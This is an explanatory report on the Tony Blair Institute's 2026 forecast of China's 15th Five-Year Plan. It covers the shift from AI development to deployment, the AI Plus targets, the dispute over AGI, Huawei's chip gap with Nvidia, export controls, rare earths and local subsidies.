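# Ruby Osman and the Tony Blair Institute on China's AI Strategy and Industrial Policy

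## Who is Ruby Osman, and what has she published on China's AI strategy?

Ruby Osman is a policy adviser who leads work on China at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a not-for-profit that the former British prime minister Tony Blair set up to advise governments. In February 2026, TBI published *Preparing for “Changes Unseen in a Century”*, a paper on what to expect from China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national economic and social priorities for 2026 to 2030. China adopted the plan about three weeks later. The paper's main prediction about technology was that Beijing would shift its focus from developing artificial intelligence (AI) to deploying it across industry. This is a prediction about industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, procurement or state investment. The prediction matters outside China because much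 of the American debate treats AI as a race to build the most capable model, and a rival that competes mainly on how widely it uses AI would call for a different response.

Osman's field is Chinese politics and diplomacy. According to the profile *Ruby Osman* by the British Foreign Policy Group (BFPG), a think tank on whose advisory board she sits, she works on how changes inside China affect its dealings with other countries, including Britain, and helps senior leaders develop their own China strategies. She also sits on the China committee of the Institute of Directors, a British business body, and earlier co-founded the Oxford Silk Road Society, a think tank. She has appeared on the BBC, Reuters and LBC and has written for TIME, Newsweek and the South China Morning Post. BFPG describes those articles as covering China's foreign and domestic policy but doesn't list their titles, and it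 doesn't mention AI, chips or technology policy in the profile. Nothing on China's AI strategy can be firmly credited to her by name, so the institute's papers have to serve as the source on that subject.

The institute publishes a great deal on AI. In its profile *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, the Asian Development Bank describes the institute as advising political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, with technology a part of all three. The institute's publications page, *Shaping policy & debate*, offers recommendations to help leaders "govern effectively in the age of AI". Subjects include building an AI-enabled state, open-source strategies for middle powers and the public backlash against AI. The institute generally advises governments to embrace AI with confidence and bring the public along, which may incline it to view a Chinese plan to adopt AI favourably. Its reading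 of the Chinese documents could still be right, but this is a reason to check it against the Plan itself and other researchers' work.

AI was sometimes a side subject in the institute's earlier work on China. *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* (2024) is about how Britain should build up its expertise on China, and it gives technology as one of the reasons but doesn't give an account of China's AI strategy. The institute listed AI among the areas where China was directing significant resources, along with nuclear capabilities, critical minerals and semiconductors. It argued that China's leadership now ties the country's long-term security to innovation in critical technologies, and in support it counted eight technocrats with science or engineering backgrounds among the 24 top leaders. It also described the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 as a Chinese bid to shape international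 AI standards and give developing countries more representation.

### The February 2026 paper and its author

The 2026 paper comes closer to one, although most of it is about other subjects. Its title borrows a phrase from Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, who describes the world as undergoing great changes unseen in a century. In the paper, the institute makes predictions in five areas: science and technology, foreign policy, trade and investment, wasteful competition between Chinese provinces and firms, and talent. AI is central to the predictions about science and technology and comes up occasionally in the others.

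Osman may well have contributed to the paper, but it has no named author. She leads the institute's China work, and the paper's theme fits her field. In it, the institute argues that Beijing's success with problems at home will determine how much risk it takes abroad. In *Architectures of Intelligence* (2026), Sam Olsen, a newsletter writer who discussed the paper ten days after it came out, credited only the institute. The evidence for Osman's involvement is circumstantial, so the arguments are best treated as the institute's.

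### How China makes a Five-Year Plan

The paper interprets official documents, and how much anyone can learn from them depends on how the Party produces them. Peter Harris, a senior fellow at the New Zealand Contemporary China Research Centre, gives an independent account of that process in *Plenums and Plans in China* (2026). China took the idea of Five-Year Plans from the Soviet Union and adopted its first in 1953. The early plans set detailed quantitative targets and were meant to build heavy industry, partly with the surplus from agriculture. Mao Zedong's campaigns repeatedly disrupted them. After the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s, which brought widespread famine, national planning stopped for a time.

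After the post-Mao reforms began in 1979, the plans became more regular and less prescriptive. In 2003 the planning commission, which China had modelled on the Soviet agency Gosplan, absorbed a think tank on market reforms and became the National Development and Reform Commission. In 2006 the authorities changed the word for "plan" in the documents' name from *jihua* to *guihua*. Both are translated into English as "plan", but *guihua* is broader and less specific, closer to strategic guidance. The Tony Blair Institute says the switch signalled the move from prescription to guidance, and Harris also sees it as the symbol of a change that was already under way.

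Officials still have to take guidance in this sense seriously. The 15th Plan has both binding and non-binding targets, and its drafters state in the preface that they mean to "guide and regulate the behaviour of social actors". But the leadership no longer tries to run the economy by numbers from the centre. In the 14th Plan, for 2021 to 2025, it even dropped the multi-year target for economic growth, though the government still sets an annual one each March.

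The institute says preparations for a five-year plan begin at least two years before its adoption. The first visible step for the 15th Plan came in July 2024, when the Party's Central Committee, a body of about two hundred senior members, passed a resolution setting out priorities. It did so at its Third Plenum, the third full meeting of its five-year term, which usually deals with economic and social policy. Harris presumes that Party bodies and the National Development and Reform Commission had already drafted the resolution and cleared it with Xi, though exactly how is unclear.

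Consultation on the Plan ran from January to October 2025. A working group under Xi sent six research teams to the provinces and drew on 35 research projects in Beijing and four national symposiums. In August senior officials, including retired ones, saw a draft. The Political Bureau and its Standing Committee, the Party's two highest bodies, then revised it over at least five meetings. In October the Central Committee's Fourth Plenum issued the Recommendations, the Party's guidance on what the Plan should contain. In earlier cycles the Fifth Plenum did this, but the Third Plenum had met late, which shortened the timetable. The National People's Congress, China's parliament, approved the finished Plan on 12 March 2026. Ministries and provinces base their own Five-Year Plans on the national one, which passes the centre's priorities down through the state.

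It is clear from both accounts that the Party is in charge of a Five-Year Plan throughout, although the plan is formally a government document that parliament adopts. Harris thinks "rubber stamp" is slightly unfair to the National People's Congress, which helps prepare legislation, but he also says it is firmly under Party control and routinely willing to endorse the Party's decisions.

The two accounts differ on how open the consultation is. The institute calls it one of the liveliest policy-making processes in the Chinese political cycle and stresses that participants range from academics and businesses to members of the public, who sent in more than 3 million suggestions. Harris gives a lower figure of more than a million comments, which officials condensed into some 1,500 suggestions. He sees few radical proposals, if any, in the draft or the Plan, and names some that a freer discussion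 might have produced, such as reform of rural land ownership, a smaller role for ineffective state-owned firms, or a revaluation of the currency. He concludes that the consultations must have been narrow, "even humdrum". Both descriptions could be true, since many people may comment on a short list of acceptable options.

Five-Year Plans are easier to forecast because earlier commitments limit what the drafters can choose. The 15th Plan has to carry forward more than 300 reform measures due by 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, bring China's carbon emissions to their peak by 2030, and prepare for the Party's 2035 goal of "basically achieving socialist modernisation". Little is left to settle by the time the Central Committee publishes its Recommendations. Harris compared the finished Plan with the Recommendations and found that it follows them closely. The Plan has 18 chapters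 to the Recommendations' 15 and says somewhat more about scientific self-reliance, housing and people's livelihoods, but it covers the same main topics. The institute's decision to forecast the Plan from the Recommendations was therefore sound, at least for the broad subjects.

### Comparing the Recommendations of 2020 and 2025

The institute compared the Central Committee's Recommendations of 2025 with those of 2020, which had guided the 14th Plan. The two texts are alike enough for differences between them to be meaningful. Harris notes that each has 15 chapters and 60 sections, with similar headings and some similar contents. The institute says individual clauses also tend to carry over from one set of Recommendations to the next, so it treats any insertion or deletion as a significant sign of changing priorities.

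New or altered wording is one kind of evidence. In 2020 the Central Committee wanted China to "actively participate in" reforming global governance, but in 2025 it wanted China to "lead" the international order in a more just direction. It also added a clause on extending the reach and appeal of Chinese civilisation, and an explicit list of industrial fields critical to national security, including AI, drones and biology.

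Keyword counts are a cruder tool. Mentions of "self-reliance", Beijing's term for not depending on foreign suppliers for critical technology, almost doubled between the two texts, and mentions of AI quadrupled. The rise in AI mentions is less striking given that the 2020 text came out two years before ChatGPT, and almost any government writing an economic plan in 2025 would have mentioned AI more often than it had five years earlier. The count shows that AI matters more to the drafters, but not what they want to do with it. Counts can also miss changes in how a term is used. "National security" is as prominent as in 2020, but the institute finds that the drafters now tie it more closely to technological self-sufficiency.

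The Chinese authorities use "involution" (*neijuan*) for competition so intense that it wastes resources and destroys profits. The term is one of the new concepts of 2025, but a search for "involution" in the official English translation would miss it because the translators wrote "rat-race competition".

The choice of documents also matters. Analysts at Griffith University counted key terms in the official communiqué of the 2024 Third Plenum and compared it with the one from 2013, skipping the plenum in between, reasoning that the 2013 meeting had brought landmark reforms. That is defensible, but a different comparison might have made different things look new. The institute avoids this problem by comparing two consecutive Recommendations, though it cannot tell a long trend from a single jump with only two texts.

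In 2020, the Central Committee listed innovation first among its priorities and industrial upgrading second. The institute expected the two to swap places in the new Plan, and this is a large part of its case for a shift from developing AI to deploying it. However, "high-level opening up" moved the most, rising from ninth place to fifth.

That jump and the text's repeated stress on self-reliance seem to conflict, but the institute reconciles them by taking "high-level" to mean that China will open its economy to foreigners selectively. The clauses underneath cover closer alignment with international trade rules, support for Chinese firms going abroad, efforts to attract foreign investment in fields such as advanced manufacturing and green technology, and a phased opening of services such as finance and health care. The leadership welcomes openness that makes other countries depend more on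 China and resists openness that would make China depend on them. The higher ranking therefore shows that the subject has become more pressing, but only the clauses show what kind of opening Beijing intends.

Opening up's fifth place in the ranking also doesn't mean that the economy is becoming more open or that the policy will succeed. Foreign direct investment into China fell by 9.5 per cent in 2025, the third yearly fall in a row. That decline may be part of the reason opening up rose in the ranking, since leaders have reason to give a goal higher priority when they are missing it.

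This sort of comparison can show only what the leadership wants its own officials to regard as important. That is useful because officials act on it. The institute describes local governments as often "hyper-responsive" to signals from the centre, so a change of wording in Beijing can redirect money in the provinces. The method still involves some guesswork. In 2017 remarks that appear in the Australian Department of Defence's *The Looking Glass* (2022), the analysts Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton said that close reading of Party documents can reveal a shift in policy concepts, but warned that it often relies on assumptions that "paper over information gaps". Outsiders rarely have access to the policymakers who could confirm or correct those assumptions.

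The Central Committee writes its Recommendations before anyone has carried them out, so they can't show results. Some stated aims go unmet for years. According to the Council on Geostrategy's *China's 2024 Third Plenum*, Chinese leaders had been trying for over a decade to shift the economy towards household consumption, "so far without success". The Party's reports on its own record are not much help either. In its July 2024 resolution, the Central Committee declared that it had met all the goals it set in 2013. One contributor to *Third Plenum Hot Takes*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, listed that claim among the reasons for finding the document disappointing, and also complained that the leaders had focused on what they wanted to happen and left out how they would bring it about.

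The institute cites trade figures and China's hold on rare earth supplies, rather than the wording of the Recommendations, as evidence that self-reliance has worked. Equivalent evidence for AI would cover how many Chinese firms use it, what they use it for, and how it affects their output.

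## Does China put deploying AI ahead of building the most advanced models?

The Tony Blair Institute expected "industrial upgrading" to replace "innovation-driven development" as the Party's top priority. Innovation-driven development means making new Chinese technology the main engine of growth, while industrial upgrading means using AI, robotics and other new technologies in industry to raise productivity. The institute describes the change as a move from development to diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy.

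The institute sees two motives for the change. One is pressure from abroad. Chinese factories that use AI well can make goods that appeal to markets other than the United States, so tariffs and technology controls do less damage. The other is an ageing population. If output depends less on the number of workers, as in "dark" factories that run with hardly any staff, China can keep getting richer as its people grow older. This helps explain why the leadership wants AI in old industries as well as new ones. Countries usually give up low-value manufacturing as they develop, but Beijing wants to make the world's most competitive products in both robotics and cheap consumer goods.

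Both motives have some support in the official texts. The Central Committee's 2025 Recommendations, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, list demographic change among the country's new economic problems. The finished Plan calls for robots in sectors that are short of workers and for supply chains that can withstand shocks.

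Other researchers suggest further reasons. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Plan, CSET's translation manager Ben Murphy notes that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States. Their researchers often have weak links to the companies that could turn discoveries into products. Control may be another reason. According to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), Chinese officials want domestic AI use that they can monitor and steer.

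The institute also suggests that wide use could help China to invent better AI. It mentions "adoption-invention feedback loops" only briefly. The idea is that when factories and hospitals use a model, they find its faults, produce data about real tasks and pay for improvements. Developers then build a better model, more organisations adopt it, and the advantage grows with each round. The Chinese officials who drafted the Plan are counting on something similar, as they want high-value uses to drive improvements in models. The institute, though, treats this as a possibility that depends on Chinese firms, and it gives no example of such a loop at work.

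The institute describes China's shift towards deployment more strongly in the paper's summary than in the chapter itself. In the summary, it says Beijing is "rejecting a US-style frontier 'race' in favour of deployment at scale". In the chapter, it says only that Beijing puts as much emphasis on diffusion as on frontier models, the most capable AI models, and that it isn't "purely" pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A country working as hard on frontier models as any other could fit the chapter's description but not the summary's.

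### The Plan adopted in March 2026

The institute was right about the ranking. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an EU-funded translation of the adopted text, covers building a modern industrial system in the first part after the introduction and self-reliance in science and technology in the next.

But the swap is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The part on industry includes a good deal of development, such as better chip manufacturing and new models for humanoid robots. Most of the provisions on using AI are in Part Four, after the parts on industry and science. Within Part Four, the chapter on computing power, algorithms and data comes before the chapter on applications. If order alone showed importance, development would still rank first for AI itself.

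The Plan's content supports the institute's view better than its order does. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a close reading by the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a two-step logic in which China first builds foundations in chips, data and algorithms, then uses AI to raise productivity. The previous Plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the new one focuses on productive use. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute goes further in DigiChina's forum, calling AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation.

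Most of the detail on deployment comes under AI Plus, the government's programme for putting AI to use across the economy and public services. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. In industry, the government wants AI used at every stage from design to operations, including for breeding crops and forecasting the output of new energy sources. It also wants AI-assisted diagnosis in local clinics, AI teaching assistants in schools, and AI-enabled phones and computers on sale. It is more cautious about its own use of large language models, which is to proceed in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner".

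The Plan also includes frontier research. AI comes first in the drafters' list of frontier sciences, with work on high-performance chips, new kinds of model, and interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs). The drafters also want feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. None of the Plan's 20 headline indicators measures the adoption of AI. The three on innovation reward producing technology rather than using it. They cover research spending (which is to grow by more than 7 per cent a year), high-value patents, and the output of core digital industries as a share of GDP.

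Counts of how often the Plan mentions AI differ widely. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's forum, found 52 mentions, against six in the 2021 Plan, while AI Safety in China found 30. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* gives more than 50 for the draft that delegates received before the vote. Late revisions might explain some of the gap, but the drafters are unlikely to have cut two-fifths of the mentions in the final days, and different counting rules are a more likely explanation. For example, the box on AI Plus has the term in its title and all six of its headings, so leaving out headings would lower the total considerably.

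### What the AI Plus targets measure

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the programme's best-known targets in August 2025, seven months before the Plan. In CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027, and their "adoption rate" is to exceed 90 per cent by 2030. The target for 2035 is for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy", and it has no percentage.

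These targets cover the use of two kinds of product, agents and smart terminals, rather than the share of firms that use AI or the share of work that AI does. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and smart terminals include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. The State Council doesn't say what the percentages are based on, which could be people, households, companies or devices in use. Depending on the answer, China could get a long way towards 90 per cent through people replacing their phones, with little change in how its factories work.

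The United States Studies Centre in Sydney also found no guidance on how officials would measure penetration. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* paraphrases the 2027 target as 70 per cent of the country adopting AI devices and agents, which is more definite than the original. ChinaTalk calls the targets more symbolic than rigorous, but expects them to push ministries, provinces and cities to create programmes that show their commitment.

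Later policies for single industries set numerical targets. In CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, officials plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. In October 2026 the industry ministry published a plan for software, which ChinaTechNews's *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) summarises. By 2028 the ministry wants 100 flagship agent applications and AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies.

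### The dispute over AGI

The Plan calls for work on AGI in a single phrase, "exploring pathways towards general AI", in a sentence that also covers AI agents and robotics. EUCLERA's version has "actively exploring", but the Chinese text in Sinocism's bilingual edition, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has no word for "actively". The difference could come from the translator or from a late revision, since Sinocism's edition carries a notice that the finally approved wording takes precedence. The Plan also calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but this appears under brain science and commentators have paid it little attention.

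Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That seems too strong, because the State Council's 2017 AI plan already used the same Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for a line of research on mathematical models. The term is also ambiguous. The writer Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum, translates it as "general-purpose" AI, which describes how widely a tool can be used, whereas American definitions of AGI usually involve human-like intelligence. Trivium China reads "exploring" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that making today's models bigger is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea.

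*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest argument that Beijing does want AGI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published it before the Plan. Johnson argues that the Party treats frontier research and diffusion as supporting each other, because diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy while frontier research brings control over core technology. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted frontiers, and in April 2025 he told the Political Bureau to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

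Johnson's local evidence is more concrete. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI that aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city issued measures for exploring "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai and Anhui later set up their own programmes. He is less convincing on AI Plus, which he says made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. The passages he cites are about devices, agents and foundation models, and the link to AGI is his own interpretation.

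However, RAND, an American research institute, found in its 2025 report *Full Stack* that Chinese policymakers were not focused on a race to AGI. ChinaTalk likewise sees AI Plus as a programme of experiments with industrial and social uses rather than "abstract visions" of AGI. Costigan adds that the government's annual work report for 2026 didn't mention AGI, which suggests officials see it as a long-term aim.

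These positions conflict less than they seem to. Johnson shows that parts of the Chinese state fund AGI research, while RAND's finding is about whether policymakers are racing to reach AGI first. A government can fund the research for years without racing. The State Council set dates and percentages for devices and agents, but the Plan has neither for general AI. This fits the institute's chapter, which gives diffusion and frontier work similar weight, better than the outright rejection in its summary.

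The government's top priority also doesn't determine what Chinese companies build. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI developer DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, and the chief executive of Alibaba has called its arrival a certainty.

### How much Chinese firms use AI

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, accepts that Beijing is betting on diffusion but doubts that the strategy will work. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, she writes that rapid automation could disrupt the labour market, that state-owned firms and government agencies may be too rigid to reorganise around AI, and that local governments are short of cash. She also suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better measure of success than the number of robots.

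Official figures suggest that AI is already widely used in China. On 1 December 2026, *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the National Development and Reform Commission put the penetration of AI in key industries above 80 per cent. Xinhua's Korean-language article *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026) reports that just over a third of large Chinese manufacturers use AI in key applications. Both figures can be true, since an industry can use AI widely in its offices and rarely on its production lines. The AI Plus targets are for devices and agents, which neither figure measures, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't mean that China has already passed its goal for 2027.

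Surveys also show high use of AI. The accounting firm KPMG found that 81 per cent of the Chinese companies it surveyed had deployed agents in their technology or IT departments, against 69 per cent worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) of 4 December. IT departments are probably the easiest place to start, and a company with one agent there counts the same as a company with hundreds. In another survey, by the recruitment platform Zhaopin and several universities, 47.8 per cent of professionals used AI every day, up 16.3 percentage points in a year. But about half of firms had vague rules or none on who owns what AI produces, an example of the slow institutional change that Arcesati worries about.

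The evidence on returns is more mixed. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports a survey of 205 executives in which almost half of companies said that returns from AI had fallen short of expectations, and many could not work out what the return was. But the International Labour Organization found efficiency gains of 20 to 30 per cent at some Chinese manufacturers, though it is unclear how typical those gains are.

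A washing-machine parts maker in Xinhua's article shows why it is hard to work out whether deploying AI saves money. The Qingdao company used AI to cut about a week from the development of new orders, and its manager says this saves more than 3 million yuan a year. But a dedicated team of 80 people first spent a year collecting and cleaning technical drawings. The annual saving is less than 40,000 yuan per team member, so the preparation probably cost more than the first year's gain, unless other factories can reuse the data.

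The Plan does include an indicator close to the one Arcesati prefers, labour productivity. It grew by 6.1 per cent in 2025, and the drafters want it to keep growing faster than GDP until 2030. But the indicator covers the whole economy, so even a good result would not show how much of the growth came from AI.

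## How does the Chinese state support AI chips, companies and talent?

Running AI across a whole economy takes a great deal of computing power, and the Tony Blair Institute sees the chips that provide it as China's greatest vulnerability. China is short of the most advanced chips and relies on foreign software to design chips and foreign machines to make them. Other countries rely on China for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The institute presents Beijing's chip programme as a race to close China's gap in chips before other countries can close theirs in rare earths.

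### How far Chinese chips trail Nvidia's

Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment, designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, by Somala and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of the B300 from Nvidia, the American market leader. It has half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei will also make fewer chips in 2026, about 1.5 million against Nvidia's 6 million or so. Nvidia's chips for the year will therefore provide roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

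The main cause is manufacturing. A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors fit on it, and SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can't pack them as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Denser chips require lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, that US export controls keep out of China. Somala and Bye think Chinese replacements are unlikely until after 2030. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former American official Chris McGuire calls these machines the hardest thing on earth for China to replicate, so he thinks China's success in other industries is a poor guide to how it will do in this one. He adds that Huawei has no trouble designing chips. In 2019 it designed the world's most powerful AI chip, judging by its specifications, and TSMC made it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei's next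 AI chip was made in China and was substantially worse.

Huawei can partly work around the problem. It can build bigger chips, though these cost more and have more defects. It can also design chips for less precise arithmetic, which suits much of the newest AI work. Stacking layers of circuits would let it fit far more transistors on a chip, but Ascend chips won't have this until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's reportedly will. Huawei also plans to wire 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. McGuire accepts that such systems may work well, but says their size matters little if Huawei can't make enough chips to fill many of them. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). McGuire didn't expect Huawei to match the H100 until the end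 of that year.

Comparisons of speed may also make Huawei's chips look better than they are. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, which has figures up to spring 2025, describes frequent crashes and a software platform much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Developers have used CUDA to write most AI models. DeepSeek considered Huawei's best chip at the time inadequate for training.

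The adopted Five-Year Plan calls for better chip manufacturing and research on high-performance chips, but none of its headline innovation indicators measures progress in chips.

### Limits on chip sales from both governments

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022, when the Biden administration blocked sales of high-end models such as Nvidia's A100. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) traces the changes since then. Officials broadened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration also halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It reversed that decision three months later, then announced a 15 per cent fee on the sales. It has since begun to license the more powerful H200. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official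 in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Beijing has been more reluctant to let the H200 in. In July 2026 it told Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that they could buy a limited number. Companies had to say how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who saw the purchases as temporary relief for companies short of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the aim. The first deliveries were small, with ByteDance and Tencent receiving about 10,000 chips each, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, explains that American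 licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those have to stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 computes about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, so the stockpile has as much computing power as roughly 1.2 million Ascend 950s, which is most of what Huawei will make this year. Beijing is giving up that computing power to protect demand for Chinese chips, which leaves less in the short run for the AI deployment it wants.

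ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, likewise reports that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon are set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. But a large market share doesn't show that their chips are as good as Nvidia's, because the US and Chinese governments are both restricting Nvidia.

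Chinese companies can also use American chips in data centres abroad. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in a US policy journal, describes them turning to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to make up for the shortage at home. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop companies based in countries such as China from training advanced models on American chips in other people's data centres, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The new rule also requires licences for sales to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The commerce secretary has wide discretion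 over which buyers need extra safeguards, as Wang (2026) notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, so it is still unclear how strict the rule will be.

### Rare earths as leverage

The institute says China's control of rare earth supplies has helped it push back against American pressure on trade and technology. Beijing restricted exports of certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Beijing then suspended the October controls under a deal that followed a summit between Xi and Donald Trump.

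In its February paper, the institute predicted that China was unlikely to return to sweeping restrictions on every country and would instead single out countries or sectors. China had already restricted rare earth exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister commented on a possible conflict over Taiwan. The prediction has held so far. In November 2026 Beijing extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) notes that the suspension also covers controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. A separate suspension of restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States now runs to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Both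 extensions last only two months, so Beijing can still threaten to bring the controls back while it negotiates.

The institute doesn't estimate how soon other countries could replace Chinese rare earths, so it is hard to say who is ahead in the contest it describes. But if Somala and Bye are right about chips, those countries have at least until 2030 to find other suppliers.

### What the state does for Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek

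MERICS found that the Chinese government spends most heavily on chips, leaves the software for building AI models to large technology companies, and gives model developers much less direct help. Its main national chip fund, the "Big Fund", had 139 billion yuan in its first phase from 2014 and 204 billion in its second. In 2024 the government announced a third phase of 340 billion. The results are mixed, as the high-profile chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup collapsed, but SMIC and the memory maker YMTC now lead the Chinese industry.

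Of the four companies, Huawei works most closely with the state. MERICS calls it the de facto leader of the chip industry's "national team", with access to as much as 70 per cent of SMIC's most advanced chipmaking capacity. Huawei's investment arm buys stakes along the supply chain, often together with a fund owned by the city of Shenzhen. State support for Huawei may slow its domestic rivals, because other Chinese chip designers must compete for the rest of SMIC's capacity.

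Baidu and Alibaba work mainly on software and models. In 2016 Baidu released PaddlePaddle, a toolkit for building AI models. Chinese industry uses it fairly widely, partly because it comes with ready-trained models for common industrial tasks. Baidu also runs the chatbot Ernie Bot. Alibaba rents out computing power through its cloud business and develops Qwen, a leading family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. It also runs ModelScope, a site for sharing models like the American platform Hugging Face, which China has banned. Alibaba has some ties to local government. In 2017 it set up a research laboratory with Zhejiang province and Zhejiang University.

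The institute names only one Chinese AI company, DeepSeek, and presents its R1 model as a prominent case of home-grown innovation. According to MERICS's fuller explanation, developers like DeepSeek benefited from open research worldwide and from China closing its home market to leading Western models. R1 is therefore weak evidence that state funding produces innovation, though protection from foreign competitors may have helped.

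Public money for AI companies has grown since then. According to American Affairs, China now has a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, and the state-owned Bank of China announced plans in January 2025 for 1 trillion yuan in funding across the AI industry, including chips. Cities also issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power. Beijing refunds 40 per cent for Chinese-made computing power and 30 per cent for foreign, so its voucher also subsidises Chinese chips. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes a model open source and 5 million yuan for AI products used in manufacturing or heavy industry, in line with the central government's emphasis on deployment.

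### Why provinces build the same industries

Many of these subsidies come from local governments that compete with each other. The institute says local officials respond quickly to signals from Beijing but coordinate poorly among themselves. The American Affairs essay adds that officials win promotion through visible achievements in favoured industries while in post. When Beijing makes advanced chips a priority, provinces rush to build and subsidise chip companies, even those with few of the engineers or suppliers they need.

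This is how involution begins, the wasteful competition that Beijing complains about. Too many companies make similar products, prices fall, and profits become too thin to pay for innovation. The weakest companies would normally close, but local officials often keep them going because they provide jobs and tax revenue, and because Beijing also judges officials on social stability. The institute notes that rivalry between provinces was productive when headline growth was the main goal. It works less well now that Beijing wants higher-quality innovation.

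The institute expected the Plan to include four remedies:

- A unified national market would remove rules on procurement, bidding and technical standards that favour local companies.
- Tax reform would divide revenue differently between the places that make goods and the places that buy them, so that a province gains less from having its own factory.
- Tighter regulation of subsidies would push local governments to support different industries.
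- New appraisals would change what officials are rewarded and punished for.

The institute doubts that a single Five-Year Plan can resolve all of this. Closing a surplus factory may help the industry as a whole, but the town that loses it suffers most of the harm.

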